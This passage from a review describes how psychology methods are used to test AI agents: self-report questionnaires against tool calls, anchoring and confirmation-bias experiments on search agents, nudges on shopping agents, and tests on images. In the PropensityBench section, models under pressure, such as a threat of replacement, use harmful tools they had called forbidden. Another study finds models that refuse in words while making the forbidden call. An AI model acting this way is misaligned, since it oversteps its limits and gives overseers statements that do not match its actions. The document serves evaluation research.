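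Priming fits the sycophancy results well. The models gave fairly similar questionnaire answers whether the questionnaire and the task shared a conversation or were in separate ones, but their behaviour changed when the questionnaire was no longer in context. Qwen 235B's behaviour almost reversed, with a correlation of −0.96 between the two arrangements. Separate conversations are the better guide to real use, because customers don't usually give an assistant a questionnaire before asking for a refund.

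A link between a model's questionnaire answers and its actions is better evidence of a disposition if it persists when the two are tested in separate conversations. This doesn't prove that the link is a property of the model alone, because the separate conversations still shared a temperature, a seed and a system prompt. If a system prompt makes a model both report and show more caution, the link is a property of the model under that prompt. Hagendorff and colleagues gave a similar warning.

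Kocielnik and colleagues gave the models 30 detailed personas to play. The personas generally made self-reports more consistent between conversations, but no model that had lost its overall link regained it.

### Items that reveal what they measure

Self-reports may be consistent because models recognise what the questions are about. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave eight open-weight models long and short questionnaires on values and personality. They also measured the probability each model assigned to 520 prepared replies to real requests for advice or opinions. Earlier work with human raters had linked many of these replies to particular values and traits.

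The long and short questionnaires ranked a model's values and traits similarly, with average rank correlations of 0.74 and 0.77. The average correlations between the questionnaires and the reply probabilities were only 0.11 to 0.31. People's questionnaire answers did help predict which replies they identified with, so the two methods can be related. But the models didn't write the replies, and chance can easily change a ranking of only five personality traits.

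Questionnaire items contain obvious clues to the trait they measure, which models can use to give consistent, socially desirable answers. When Song and colleagues rewrote the items to hide the clues, answers about the same trait became less consistent. In a study by Salecha and colleagues, cited in *The Personality Trap* (2026), models also described themselves more favourably on Big Five surveys once they could infer that they were being evaluated.

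Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *ActTraitBench*, tried to make the behavioural side harder to fault. They wrote short scenarios that ask for a number from 0 to 99, such as how much extra to pay for something, and then a reason. GPT-5.4 converts each response into a trait score from 1 to 5. The researchers tested the scenarios on people and kept 11 whose scores correlated with the matching questionnaire scores, at 0.21 to 0.54. Because they revised or replaced scenarios that failed, these correlations may be somewhat too high. The measure of inconsistency is

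$$G = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\left(K_i^{(m)} - D_i^{(m)}\right)^2$$

where $K_i$ is the self-reported score for trait $i$, $D_i$ is the score from the decisions, and $M$ is the number of runs, which was three. People had a gap of 0.445. Of the 14 models, 11 had larger gaps, up to 2.17 for MiniMax-M2.5.

A low gap can be misleading. Qwen3-1.7B had the lowest gap, 0.189, because most of its scores on both measures were near the middle of the scale. A model that always answered "3" and made middling decisions would have a gap of zero without showing any personality. The large gaps are more informative. GLM-5 rated its own neuroticism at 1.08, but its decisions scored 3.39, and this trait accounts for about 60% of its total gap.

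Prompting can narrow the gap. Before each decision, Yang and colleagues had models describe their assigned personality, identify which traits mattered in the situation, and plan a consistent action, which reduced the average gap by 21%. In a comparison on seven models, just reminding the model of its personality achieved most of this reduction, which is consistent with priming. A self-description placed in the context can therefore influence a decision even if it predicted decisions poorly beforehand.

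### Comparing answers with tool calls

Nearly all the behaviour in these studies is text. In the card game, the model states how many cards it would turn over, and in *ActTraitBench* it states an amount. Neither is the same as calling `issue_refund`. Cartagena and Teixeira found that models can refuse in words while making a forbidden call, so what a model states may not match the tool calls it makes. Fewer studies compare statements with tool calls, and most of those concern rules or particular actions rather than personality.

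*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) gave 12 models simulated jobs in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and the control of AI systems. Each job has a safe tool and a harmful one that would achieve the same result. The system prompt names the harmful tool and explains the damage it would do. The safe tool always returns an error, and messages put the model under growing pressure, such as a closer deadline or a threat to replace it.

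When the researchers asked whether the harmful tool was allowed, the models answered "no" over 99% of the time on average. The table shows, for some of these models, the percentage of scenarios in which they used it. In the last column, the tool has a harmless-sounding name, but the warning is the same.

| Model | No pressure | Pressure | Pressure, harmless name |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2 | 10.5 | 40.3 |
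| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6 | 12.2 | 47.1 |
| o4-mini | 7.8 | 15.8 | 59.3 |
| GPT-4o | 4.7 | 46.1 | 61.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1 | 79.0 | 84.3 |

When asked what was allowed, the models answered correctly, but their answers didn't predict their actions. This isn't quite a failure of self-report, because the researchers didn't ask what the models would do. A person can also know a speed limit and expect to break it. The failure rates don't estimate how often models misuse tools in ordinary conditions, because only the harmful tool could finish the job and a single use in up to 156 turns counted as a failure.

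An answer that every model gives can't distinguish safe models from unsafe ones. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), three models always committed beforehand to following the rules, but broke them under pressure in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs. Their commitments didn't indicate which model would break the rules more often.

In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) used questions that left more room for different answers. The study gave ten models harmless proposed actions, such as permanently deleting a file, and had them choose whether to go ahead, ask permission, ask for missing information or refuse. It then gave them 48 of the same scenarios as tasks with working tools. All ten checked with the user less often when they had to act. The rate for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite fell from 47.5% to 4.2%.

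Even so, each model more often made the proposed call in the scenarios it more often judged safe to act on, with correlations of 0.41 to 0.75. There was no such link across models, so the judgements could help the shop find risky requests but not choose the safest model. Several things changed between the two settings, including the response format and whether the prompt mentioned permission, so the study doesn't show what caused the drop in asking. Three of the models followed explicit written rules almost perfectly, which suggests the problem lies mainly in ambiguous cases.

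The most direct test asks models to predict their own behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) does this with nine existing evaluations, several of which involve tools, including *PropensityBench* and τ²-bench. Twelve models, counting versions with and without extended reasoning separately, predicted how often they would behave in a certain way under different conditions. They also predicted the behaviour of "capable AI agents in general". The table shows the average correlation between the predictions and the model's measured behaviour.

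| Information supplied | Question about the model itself | Question about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact test items | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Asking a model about itself was no better than asking it about AI agents in general. With the exact items, the average of other models' answers about themselves did better than either, at 0.35. The models' answers seem to reflect how AI assistants behave in general, but little about how individual models differ. On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, the models predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

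The results for tool use were uneven. With the exact items from *PropensityBench*, the correlation was 0.06 for questions about the model itself and 0.43 for questions about agents in general. On τ²-bench, the questions about the model itself did slightly better, though neither set did well. For tasks with several steps, the models had to predict the whole run from the starting situation alone. Some of the leading models also misbehaved too rarely to measure which conditions made misbehaviour more likely.

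A model's past choices may be a better guide to its later actions than its statements are. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) inferred models' preferences from their decisions under uncertainty and found that these inferred preferences described later actions substantially better than the models' stated preferences did.

### A questionnaire for the shop's assistant

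The shop could write 40 refund requests, ranging from clearly valid to tempting but forbidden. It would describe each one to the assistant and ask how likely the assistant would be to issue the refund, which is much more specific than asking whether the assistant is careful. A second version would ask how likely capable AI assistants in general would be to issue each refund, to show whether the assistant's answers contain anything particular to itself.

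The assistant should answer the questionnaire inside the deployed harness, with its real system prompt and tools connected. It should then handle the 40 requests in new conversations, with `issue_refund` running in a simulator. If the harness has a memory, the tester has to clear it before the requests begin, because a saved note about the questionnaire could affect how the assistant handles them. The tester then records whether each trace contains a refund call.

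Running each request ten times would show how often the assistant issues each refund. The tester should also ask each question ten times, since the answers vary too. The tester can then calculate both the correlation and the difference between the predicted and actual rates across the 40 requests. Both are needed because an assistant could identify the riskiest requests correctly and still understate every rate. If it answers "never" for every forbidden request, its answers can't help the shop find the dangerous ones, and the shop has to rely on the recorded tool calls.

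The shop can test for priming by adding runs in which the question comes just before the request in the same conversation. If the assistant issues fewer improper refunds in those runs, the question has changed its behaviour. The shop might keep such a question as a safeguard, but it shouldn't use those runs to judge how well the questionnaire predicts ordinary service.

The number of requests limits the precision of the result. With 40 requests, an observed correlation of 0.40 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.10 to 0.63. Estimating the correlation across models would take many more models than most shops would test. With five models, a correlation of 0.40 would have an interval from about −0.75 to 0.95, so the shop would do better to compare the models' refund records directly.

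## Running psychology experiments on search and browsing agents

Psychologists can also study judgement through controlled experiments, which don't require people to describe themselves. These experiments work because the experimenter decides what every participant sees. In an anchoring study, for example, participants make an estimate and cannot look anything up.

A model with a search tool writes its own queries, opens some of the results and decides when to stop. Suppose a shop's AI assistant has to find out who damaged a parcel, and a manager's note blames the customer. If the assistant also blames the customer, it may never have opened the courier's report, or it may have read the report and discounted it. The final answer is the same either way, but the note affected what the assistant read in the first case and how it weighed the evidence in the second.

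### When the subject can calculate

Access to code changes an experiment even when there is nothing to look up. Suppose that 2% of the shop's damage claims are false, and that a fraud detector flags 90% of false claims and 10% of honest ones. The detector has just flagged a claim. How likely is it to be false? Someone who neglects the base rate, the 2%, will answer about 90%. Bayes' theorem gives a much lower figure:

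$$P(\text{false} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{0.02 \times 0.90}{0.02 \times 0.90 + 0.98 \times 0.10} = \frac{0.018}{0.116} \approx 15.5\%$$

*CogBias* (2026) traces the study of this error to Kahneman and Tversky, who argued in 1973 that people judge by how well a case fits a type and overlook how common the type is. The problem tests intuition if the subject answers at once. With a code interpreter, a model can get 15.5% from one line of Python, so its score depends largely on whether it chooses to calculate:

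$$P(\text{correct}) = c \, a_{\text{code}} + (1 - c) \, a_{\text{no code}}$$

Here $c$ is the share of runs in which the model runs code, and the $a$ terms are its accuracy with and without code. A model that is right 98% of the time with code and 40% without, and runs code half the time, scores 69%. If a new system prompt makes it run code every time, the score rises to 98%, even though its accuracy without code hasn't improved.

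Models differ greatly in how often they use tools to calculate. *From Proof to Program* (2025) found that Claude Opus 4 ran code on 99.8% of mathematics problems chosen to encourage the use of code, while GPT-5 did so on 73.7%. *MedMCP-Calc* (2026) gave models medical calculators, but the models rarely called external tools and relied mostly on what they remembered.

The tester also has to read the code, because a model can neglect the base rate by leaving the 2% out of a script, just as it can in a hasty answer. Even a correct answer doesn't prove that the reasoning was sound. In *Do Chains-of-Thoughts of Large Language Models Suffer from Hallucinations, Cognitive Biases* (2025), Gemini reached the right conclusion on a Bayesian puzzle through a wrong argument. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) has models label their own reasoning as intuitive or analytical, but these labels have the usual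 weaknesses of self-reports.

A model with extended reasoning can do this sum in text, so removing the interpreter doesn't isolate intuition. Separating intuition from calculation takes runs with neither reasoning nor code, with reasoning alone, and with code available. The tool should let the model calculate without giving it new information. *Computation, not weight access* (2026), a study of models auditing clinical prediction software, offers a design to copy: it compared runs without tools to runs with one calculation tool, which blocked imports, started each call in an empty folder and logged everything.

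### A thousand invented worlds

*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, November 2026) reports the most detailed experiment so far in which the model gathers evidence. Xiao and Yu, of Amazon Web Services, tested ten models in 1,000 invented worlds. Each world is a collection of 19 to 29 short documents, with a question and a known answer. The people and events are fictional, so a model can't answer from memory. A program wrote the documents and labelled each one by the answer it supports.

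The model can run a keyword search, which returns up to three titles with snippets, or open a document in full. Calls to either tool count towards a fixed limit. The software has each document's label, so it can record whether a search retrieved evidence for the right answer and whether the model opened it. It also records the model's final message, which judge models grade as correct, incorrect or no choice.

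The researchers adapted three effects from human psychology: anchoring, sunk cost and confirmation bias. In each experiment, they kept the question and the documents the same and changed only the model's starting conditions.

### The same documents in a different order

In the anchoring experiment, one question is who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. Three documents name Ines Ashdown, the correct answer, and two name Maren Morrow. The first page of results always contains one document for each name and a neutral one. The two conditions differ only in whether Morrow's document or Ashdown's comes first. This tests the effect of order, unlike the classic anchoring experiment, which uses an irrelevant number.

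Xiao and Yu also ran a passive version, in which the model had no tools and received all five relevant documents in full. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, seven of the ten models gave the wrong name when a document supporting that name came first. The last column covers the runs with search.

| Model | With search | All evidence supplied | Runs with no choice |
|---|---|---|---|
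| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 0.5 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 0.0 | 8% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 7.5 | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 | −1.0 | 41% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 | 0.0 | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 | 0.5 | 64% |
| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 89% |

When the models used search, putting the wrong document first raised the rate of wrong answers in nine of the ten models, by 7.6 to 66 points. The tenth, Claude Fable 5, returned so many empty responses that even the direction of its effect is uncertain. When the models were given all the evidence, an effect was detected only in Qwen3-Next.

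The two versions differ in more than whether the model searches, so comparing them does not establish that searching makes models prone to anchoring. Xiao and Yu point out that the passive version is not matched in difficulty, since it supplies the full text and the model doesn't have to open documents. The passive version also shows three documents for one name and two for the other, whereas the three-call limit in this experiment means that a model that searches once can open only two documents. If it opens one for each name, the evidence is tied, and the order of results may work mainly as a tie-breaker.

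The frequent refusals to choose fit this explanation. In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 searched once, opened both documents and accurately reported that they conflicted. The main measure counts such a run as not adopting the wrong name, so a model that seldom chooses a name can't show a large effect. GLM-5's effect of 7.6 points looks small because the model chose a name in only 8.6% of the runs with the wrong document first. When it did choose, it was wrong at least 88% of the time.

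The records of opened documents show whether a model gave the wrong name without opening the right evidence or after opening it. When the wrong document came first, Claude Opus 5 never gave the wrong name in the 58 runs in which it opened a document supporting the right one, but gave it in 43% of the other 142. MiniMax M2.5 gave the wrong name in 66% of the runs in which it opened the right evidence. An instruction to open more documents might help Claude Opus 5 but would probably do little for MiniMax. These comparisons are only descriptive, because the models' own choices of what to open determined the groups.

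The documents also have a median length of only 17 or 18 words, and the nine-word snippets often reveal the first name, so a model can learn much of a document's content without opening it. The size of the effect also depends on the interface. Earlier versions used different rules for counting calls and building the first page, and the effect for Claude Opus 5 was 7 points in one and 36 in another.

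### A failed search in the model's history

People often continue with a failing project because of what they have already put into it, which psychologists call the sunk-cost effect. To look for something similar, Xiao and Yu gave models a record of ten earlier unproductive searches. In one example, the model had to find which organisation the curator of the Norwick Trials founded, but the recorded searches were about the organising committee, which has no connection to the answer. They then checked whether the model switched to a productive line of search within its 12 new calls.

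A model might fail to switch just because ten searches make a long context. The researchers therefore added a neutral history with the same number of steps and nearly the same length, built from unrelated documents. If $p_0$, $p_N$ and $p_D$ are the rates of switching with no history, the neutral history and the dead-end history, then

$$p_0 - p_D = (p_0 - p_N) + (p_N - p_D)$$

The first bracket is the effect of having any history, and the second is the added effect of a history with a failed search. Qwen3-Next switched in 100% of runs with no history, 87% with the neutral history and 23.5% with the dead-end history. Of its 76.5-point drop, 13 points came from having any history and 63.5 from the failed search. Seven other models showed no drop from the neutral history and drops of 3.6 to 17.4 points from the dead end. MiniMax M2.5 always switched, and Claude Fable 5 was not tested because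 its safety filter blocked the invented histories.

An experiment without a neutral-history control can get even the direction of an effect wrong. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs, 2026) tested chat models on decision problems with no earlier message, after a neutral message, or after a message that expressed a human bias. On a scale from 0 (no bias) to 1 (strong bias), Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.350 with no earlier message, 0.436 after a neutral one and 0.401 after a biased one. The neutral message raised the score by 0.086, and the biased content lowered it by 0.035 from there. Without the neutral condition, the biased content would appear to have raised the score by 0.051.

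The failed searches in the dead-end result clearly influenced later ones, but a sunk-cost effect, or reluctance to waste an investment, is not the most likely reason. In some human research, the effect depends on feeling responsible for the failing decision. Xiao and Yu tested this by describing the same ten steps either as the model's own work or as notes from another assistant, and detected no difference in any model. The dead-end history also ended with an instruction to continue "from where you left off", which the model could reasonably have taken to mean that it should stay on that path.

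The researchers also rigged the results of the first five searches so that models reached a dead end on their own. Only 25 of Qwen3-Next's 200 runs continued to a search that wasn't rigged, but the model switched in 24 of those (96%), compared with 23.5% with the invented history. The few runs that got that far may have been unusual, but the gap is a reason to be careful with histories that a model didn't produce.

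### A wrong hypothesis from the user

In the confirmation experiment, the user asks who wrote an invented book of tables. In one condition, the user adds a wrong guess and asks the model to check it. Three documents support the guess, and three, including first-hand records from the time, support the right author.

The table shows how six models performed when the user supplied a wrong guess. The first three columns of figures show drops in percentage points compared with no guess. "Counter-evidence" means a document that supports the right author. The last column shows the percentage of runs that still ended with the user's wrong answer after the model opened counter-evidence.

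| Model | Accuracy | Counter-evidence retrieved | Counter-evidence opened | Wrong after opening it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 | 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 | 0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 | 6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 45 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −0.5 | 0 |

A final score would show that the guess harmed five of these models, but not at which stage, as the separate stage results do. GPT-5.6 Luna retrieved counter-evidence in 76% of runs without the guess and 20.5% with it. With the guess, Qwen3-Next still retrieved it in 66% of runs but opened it in only 39% of those. Claude Haiku 4.5 retrieved and opened counter-evidence as much with the guess as without it, but the share of runs in which it gave the wrong answer after opening counter-evidence rose from 5% to 18%.

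Luna's result depends partly on the search tool. With the guess, 79% of its queries contained the suggested name, compared with 14% without it. Searching for the name is an obvious way to check the guess, but a keyword search returns documents that contain that name. A search engine that matched meaning instead of words might have returned more balanced results for the same queries.

The experiment can't distinguish confirmation bias from trust in the user or from sycophancy. The effects were smaller and less consistent when the models formed their own hypotheses before searching, which suggests that the source of the hypothesis matters. But the models' own hypotheses also differed in content, which may account for some of the difference.

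Xiao and Yu then tried telling models to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis. Luna opened counter-evidence 34 points more often, and its accuracy rose by 30 points. GLM-5's accuracy also rose by 30 points, although it opened hardly any more counter-evidence. MiniMax opened counter-evidence 7 points more often, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points. These were exploratory tests on six models, but they show why testers shouldn't treat the number of documents opened as a measure of good judgement.

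### Nudges in an online shop

Some agents work through graphical interfaces designed for people, which shops use to influence choices. A nudge is a change in how a page presents options that makes one choice more likely without ruling out the others. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues adapted a human experiment to test two nudges on such agents (*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, September 2026). Across 3,600 runs with six models, the agent bought six groceries per run from a simulated shop, choosing between two products for each.

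In the default condition, the shop preselected one product in each pair. In the social condition, one product was labelled as having the highest customer satisfaction in its category. Each product was the target of the nudge in half the runs, so an agent unaffected by the nudge would choose the target about 50% of the time, whichever product it preferred. The table shows the estimated percentage of choices that went to the target.

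| Condition | Reasoning off | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No nudge | 50 | 49 |
| Preselected product | 92 | 86 |
| Satisfaction label | 96 | 98 |

On average, more reasoning weakened the effect of the default but slightly strengthened the effect of the label, though models differed widely. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preselected product 84% of the time without reasoning and 48% with it, so the default no longer had any effect. The Claude models chose the target every time in some conditions, leaving no room to measure a further increase.

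The researchers interpret this through dual-process theory, which divides human thinking into a fast, automatic System 1 and a slow, reflective System 2. Defaults should work mainly on the automatic system, and social information on the reflective one. The researchers claim only that the models' behaviour is similar to that of humans, not that the models contain these two systems.

In November, the same team repeated the experiment with decision models, which choose from a list of options without generating text. *Nudging Decision Models* (Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of these models chose the preselected product 97.5% to 99.9% of the time and the labelled one 75% to 96%. The team regards the stronger effect of the default as a System 1 pattern. But in the earlier study, the label had the stronger effect even with reasoning switched off, at 96% against 92%, so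 a lack of reasoning can't by itself explain why the default had the stronger effect on decision models. The two set-ups also differed slightly, and keeping a preselected product takes no click, which may affect a model that only ranks possible clicks.

Following the label isn't necessarily a mistake. The user asked for groceries for a meal with friends and gave no other preferences. Customer satisfaction is a sensible way to choose between two kinds of pasta, and a person shopping for someone else might do the same.

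### Separating a cue from everything else on the page

Controlled studies of shopping agents show how much a nudge's measured effect depends on the rest of the page. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran more than 80,000 trials with 17 models choosing between two products on separate pages. They also asked 30 people to make 50 choices each. The figures are the percentage points each feature added to the chance of choosing a product.

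| Chooser | Seen first | Higher rating | Lower price | Nudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.0 | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 |
| GPT-5 | 16.7 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 88.8 | 2.9 | −0.9 | 0.5 |

GPT-4.1 Nano almost always chose the first product it saw, which made it look immune to nudges. GPT-5 looked fairly resistant because it chose mostly by ratings. When the researchers gave both products the same rating and price, the nudge's effect on GPT-5 rose from 13.4 to 53.3 points. Adding to the prompt that the user didn't trust expert recommendations nearly eliminated the effect of those recommendations.

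Position effects are hard to remove with instructions. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) shuffled eight products on a page and found that Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all favoured the top row but preferred different columns. The bias remained when the researchers told the models to ignore position, and when they replaced the page with a plain text list. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash reversed its preference from the bottom row to the top, so a position effect measured on one version may not apply to the next.

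Choice rates also stop being informative once a cue wins nearly every time. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, dealt with this by raising the price of the product that carries the cue until models chose it only half the time. If $S(g)$ is the share of choices it wins when it costs a fraction $g$ more than its rival, the cue's price-equivalent is

$$\text{PE} = \inf\{\, g : S(g) \le \tfrac{1}{2} \,\}$$

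or the smallest price increase that cancels the cue. Six cues each won at least 95% of choices at equal prices, but their price-equivalents ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. The researchers alternated the positions of the products, and they warn that this can mislead as well. A model that always picks the first option will choose the cued product exactly half the time, which looks like indifference unless the tester reports the results for each position separately.

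Buecheler and colleagues also distinguish cues that add information from those that only reword it. "Chosen by over 10,000 customers" adds a fact, and a model might reasonably pay more for a popular product. "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" are equivalent, so preferring one to the other is a clearer sign of bias.

Tasks with one best answer avoid the problem. In *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026), the user's request makes exactly one product the best choice, for example the cheapest laptop that meets certain requirements. The researchers compared a neutral marketplace with one that sold the same products at the same prices but used eight common sales techniques, including sponsored placement and fees that appear late. Agents from five model families bought the best product 78.6% of the time in the neutral marketplace and 17.3% in the other.

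Li and colleagues also measured page visits and purchases separately. When they moved one inferior product into a sponsored slot near the top of the results, the number of runs in which the agent visited its page rose from 45 of 60 to all 60, and purchases rose from none to 48. Visibility alone can't explain the purchases, because the 45 earlier visits had led to none. In a larger catalogue of 2,112 products, GPT-5.6 Sol at high reasoning effort found the best product in 90% of neutral runs but in none of 50 runs with the sales techniques, and it never looked beyond the first of 88 pages. A revised harness made it commit to the user's criteria before browsing and check its decision before buying, which raised its success rate with the sales techniques to 80%.

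### Does a human-like error show a human-like process?

People follow defaults, favour early options and stick with failing plans, and so do many search and browsing agents. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophical paper, argues that when language models reproduce human biases, this suggests that they use heuristics, or mental shortcuts, that are at least functionally similar to ours. Shared errors can be more revealing than shared correct answers because there are many ways to be wrong, so two systems that make the same unusual mistake may well have something in common.

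The opposing answer is that models learned from text by and about people, and can reproduce a bias without its original cause. Theories of human bias often attribute it to limited attention and effort. Cherep and colleagues note that their agents lack those limits yet respond in the same direction as people, often much more strongly, and they look to training for an explanation.

In *Mimicry without understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested this kind of copying with GPT-4o and a Qwen model. They invented two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and told the models that people had preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. This preference is no evidence that people like Tenits better, since 12 is more than 11, but the models still came to favour Tenits.

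In another of their experiments, the models read scientific papers about loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. The stronger the bias reported in the paper, the more loss-averse the models' own choices were, even though the papers described it as a bias. The prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided, which may explain part of the effect. Still, the result supports the concern that a model may copy a published finding if it finds the original study in a search.

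On closer inspection, models' errors often differ from people's. *CogBattery* (2026) compares 54 open-weight models with human data on 13 tasks and cautions that models can show an effect in the same direction as people without making the same errors. For example, most of the models always placed the same wager, however likely they were to be right. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) found that models told to act like humans, without any mention of biases, mostly failed to reproduce how people's biases change with mental load.

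The two answers conflict less than they seem to. "Functionally similar" is a claim about which inputs lead to which outputs, and a model could satisfy it by copying. The evidence so far supports functional similarity for some effects, such as the influence of defaults, but not a shared mechanism. Better evidence would come from experiments in which a human-like process would produce different results from the alternatives. Xiao and Yu ran one such experiment when they compared the model's own work with someone else's, and the result did not favour the human explanation.

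### The controls such an experiment needs

Each control in the table deals with another explanation for an apparent bias.

| Other explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The model calculated the answer | Runs with and without a calculation-only tool, with every call logged |
| Any added text would have had the effect | A neutral history or sentence of the same length |
| The model favours a position | Each option in each position equally often, with results reported by position |
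| The cue is useful information | The same facts in different words, or a task with one best answer |
| The model is deferring to the user | The same hypothesis from the user, from a document and from the model itself |
| The model has read about the experiment | Invented facts, an unfamiliar structure and a check of the trace |
| People would do the same | Human participants with the same task and interface |

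The tester should also report runs with no choice separately, and decide before the first run whether they count as resisting the bias.

To compare evidence a model finds by searching fairly with evidence it is given, the tester can use a method from retrieval studies and paste each run's saved search results, in their original order, into a fresh run without tools. Psychologists call this a yoked control. In the Stellenbrook example, many of the fresh runs would receive one document for each name instead of all five. If document order mattered as much in those runs as it did during the search, the effect would come from the evidence the model had collected, and searching itself would have added nothing.

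## Testing systems that take in images or act in physical space

The evidence in a test can also be a picture. Suppose a customer sends the shop's assistant a photograph of her cracked kettle, and the assistant refuses the refund. It may have missed the crack, or detected it and misapplied the policy.

### How images and sound reach the model

A language model can receive a photograph in two ways. An encoder, usually a neural network, can cut the image into small patches and turn each patch into a vector, which the model processes together with the vectors that represent the words. Alternatively, a separate tool can describe the photograph, and the model receives only the description. Audio can also be encoded as vectors, or a transcription program can write out the words, which loses the speaker's tone. Sensor readings often arrive as numbers in a tool result or as a picture, such as a map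 drawn from a robot's laser scans.

If a describing tool leaves out a crack visible in a photograph, the model can't recover that detail, however well it reasons. But the description appears in the trace, so a tester can compare it with the photograph. If an encoder processes the photograph instead, the trace contains the photograph but not what the model extracted from it. Some harnesses shrink images before passing them to the model, so the tester should save the version that the model received.

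### Separating perception, description and reasoning

To help locate the failure, the tester asks the model the same question under three conditions: with the photograph, with an accurate description written by a person, and with the model's own description from an earlier conversation. The invented figures below show the percentage of 100 refund decisions that four imaginary models get right.

| Model | Photograph | Accurate description | Own description | Likely weakness |
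|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 71 | 70 | Applying the policy |
| B | 70 | 95 | 70 | Perceiving the damage |
| C | 70 | 95 | 50 | Perceiving and describing the damage |
| D | 70 | 95 | 93 | Using what it perceives |

An ordinary test would rate all four equally. If $I$, $A$ and $O$ are the scores with the image, the accurate description and the model's own description, the shortfall splits into three parts:

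$$100 - I = (100 - A) + (A - O) + (O - I)$$

For model D, this is $30 = 5 + 2 + 23$. Its descriptions contain nearly all the information needed, so asking it to describe each photograph before deciding might solve most of the problem. For model C, it is $30 = 5 + 45 - 20$. The negative term means the model uses details in the photograph that it doesn't write down, and a product that passed on only its descriptions would lose another 20 points.

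The accurate description can make the task easier by selecting the relevant facts, as "The kettle is cracked but the box is undamaged" does with the two facts that decide the case. The person writing the descriptions should therefore not know the question. The model's own description is also selective and may omit a decisive detail, so that condition is worth testing both with and without the question.

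Published comparisons seldom match conditions this closely. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports that, in tests with a two-armed robot, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 90% of the time on a hard object-selection test when it worked from camera images, but only 25% of the time on an easier test when it worked from text descriptions. In the text version it also had to choose from ready-made movements, so the descriptions may not have caused the lower success rate.

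### Psychology experiments with pictures

In *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models*, Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4V, Claude 3 Opus and three smaller open models on intuitive physics, causal reasoning and other people's preferences. Before each experimental question, the researchers asked easy ones about the same image, such as the background colour or the number of blocks. A model that can't count the blocks in a tower may fail to predict which will fall because it misread the image, even if it understands the physics.

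In the intuitive physics test, the models judged whether towers in 100 photographs were stable. People were right only 65.6% of the time. GPT-4V was the only model that did significantly better than chance.

The other experiments compared the models' ratings with people's. In the table, a coefficient near zero means that a model's ratings were barely related to the average human rating. The column for people compares individuals' ratings with that average.

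| Question | People | Closest model |
|---|---|---|
| How responsible is this block for the tower's stability? | 0.54 | 0.16 (GPT-4V) |
| Would this ball have gone through the gate without the other ball? | 0.85 | 0.42 (Fuyu) |
| Was one character trying to help or hinder the other? | 0.93 | 0.19 (Otter) |

The models were also poor at inferring an astronaut's preferences from the route and packages the astronaut chose. Claude 3's judgements of the packages' value came closest to people's, with a coefficient of 0.39.

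Some models gave the same answer to every image. GPT-4V always answered 100 to the question about the ball, and four of the five models never varied their responsibility ratings. The set-up may have contributed to this, because the researchers limited GPT-4V to one output token in some experiments and Claude 3 to between three and six. With those limits, neither model could reason in text before answering, which current models usually do.

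Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) followed this up in *Testing the limits of fine-tuning to improve reasoning in vision language models*. They fine-tuned models on correct answers about physics and causes in an artificial world of blocks. Each model improved in the domain it was trained on. To claim that a model has a general grasp of physics, a tester therefore needs scenes and tasks that the training didn't cover.

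Models have since caught up with people on at least one demanding visual task. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, a model examines about 20 photographs of a flat and draws its floor plan. A random plan scores 0 on average and a perfect one scores 1. Gemini 4 Carbon scores 0.586, the same as people, while Claude Opus 4.7, one of the leaders when the benchmark came out in May 2026, scores 0.245. Most models count the rooms well but have more trouble working out which rooms connect. The tie is approximate because people drew only 12 of the 50 flats. The scoring also accepts mirror images, so a high score doesn't show that a model can tell left from right.

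### Tests that text can't carry

In the Stroop task, a person names the ink colour of a word. This is harder when the word "red" is in blue ink, because reading the word interferes. Psychologists measure the congruency effect, which *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (2025) defines as the loss of performance when the two signals conflict.

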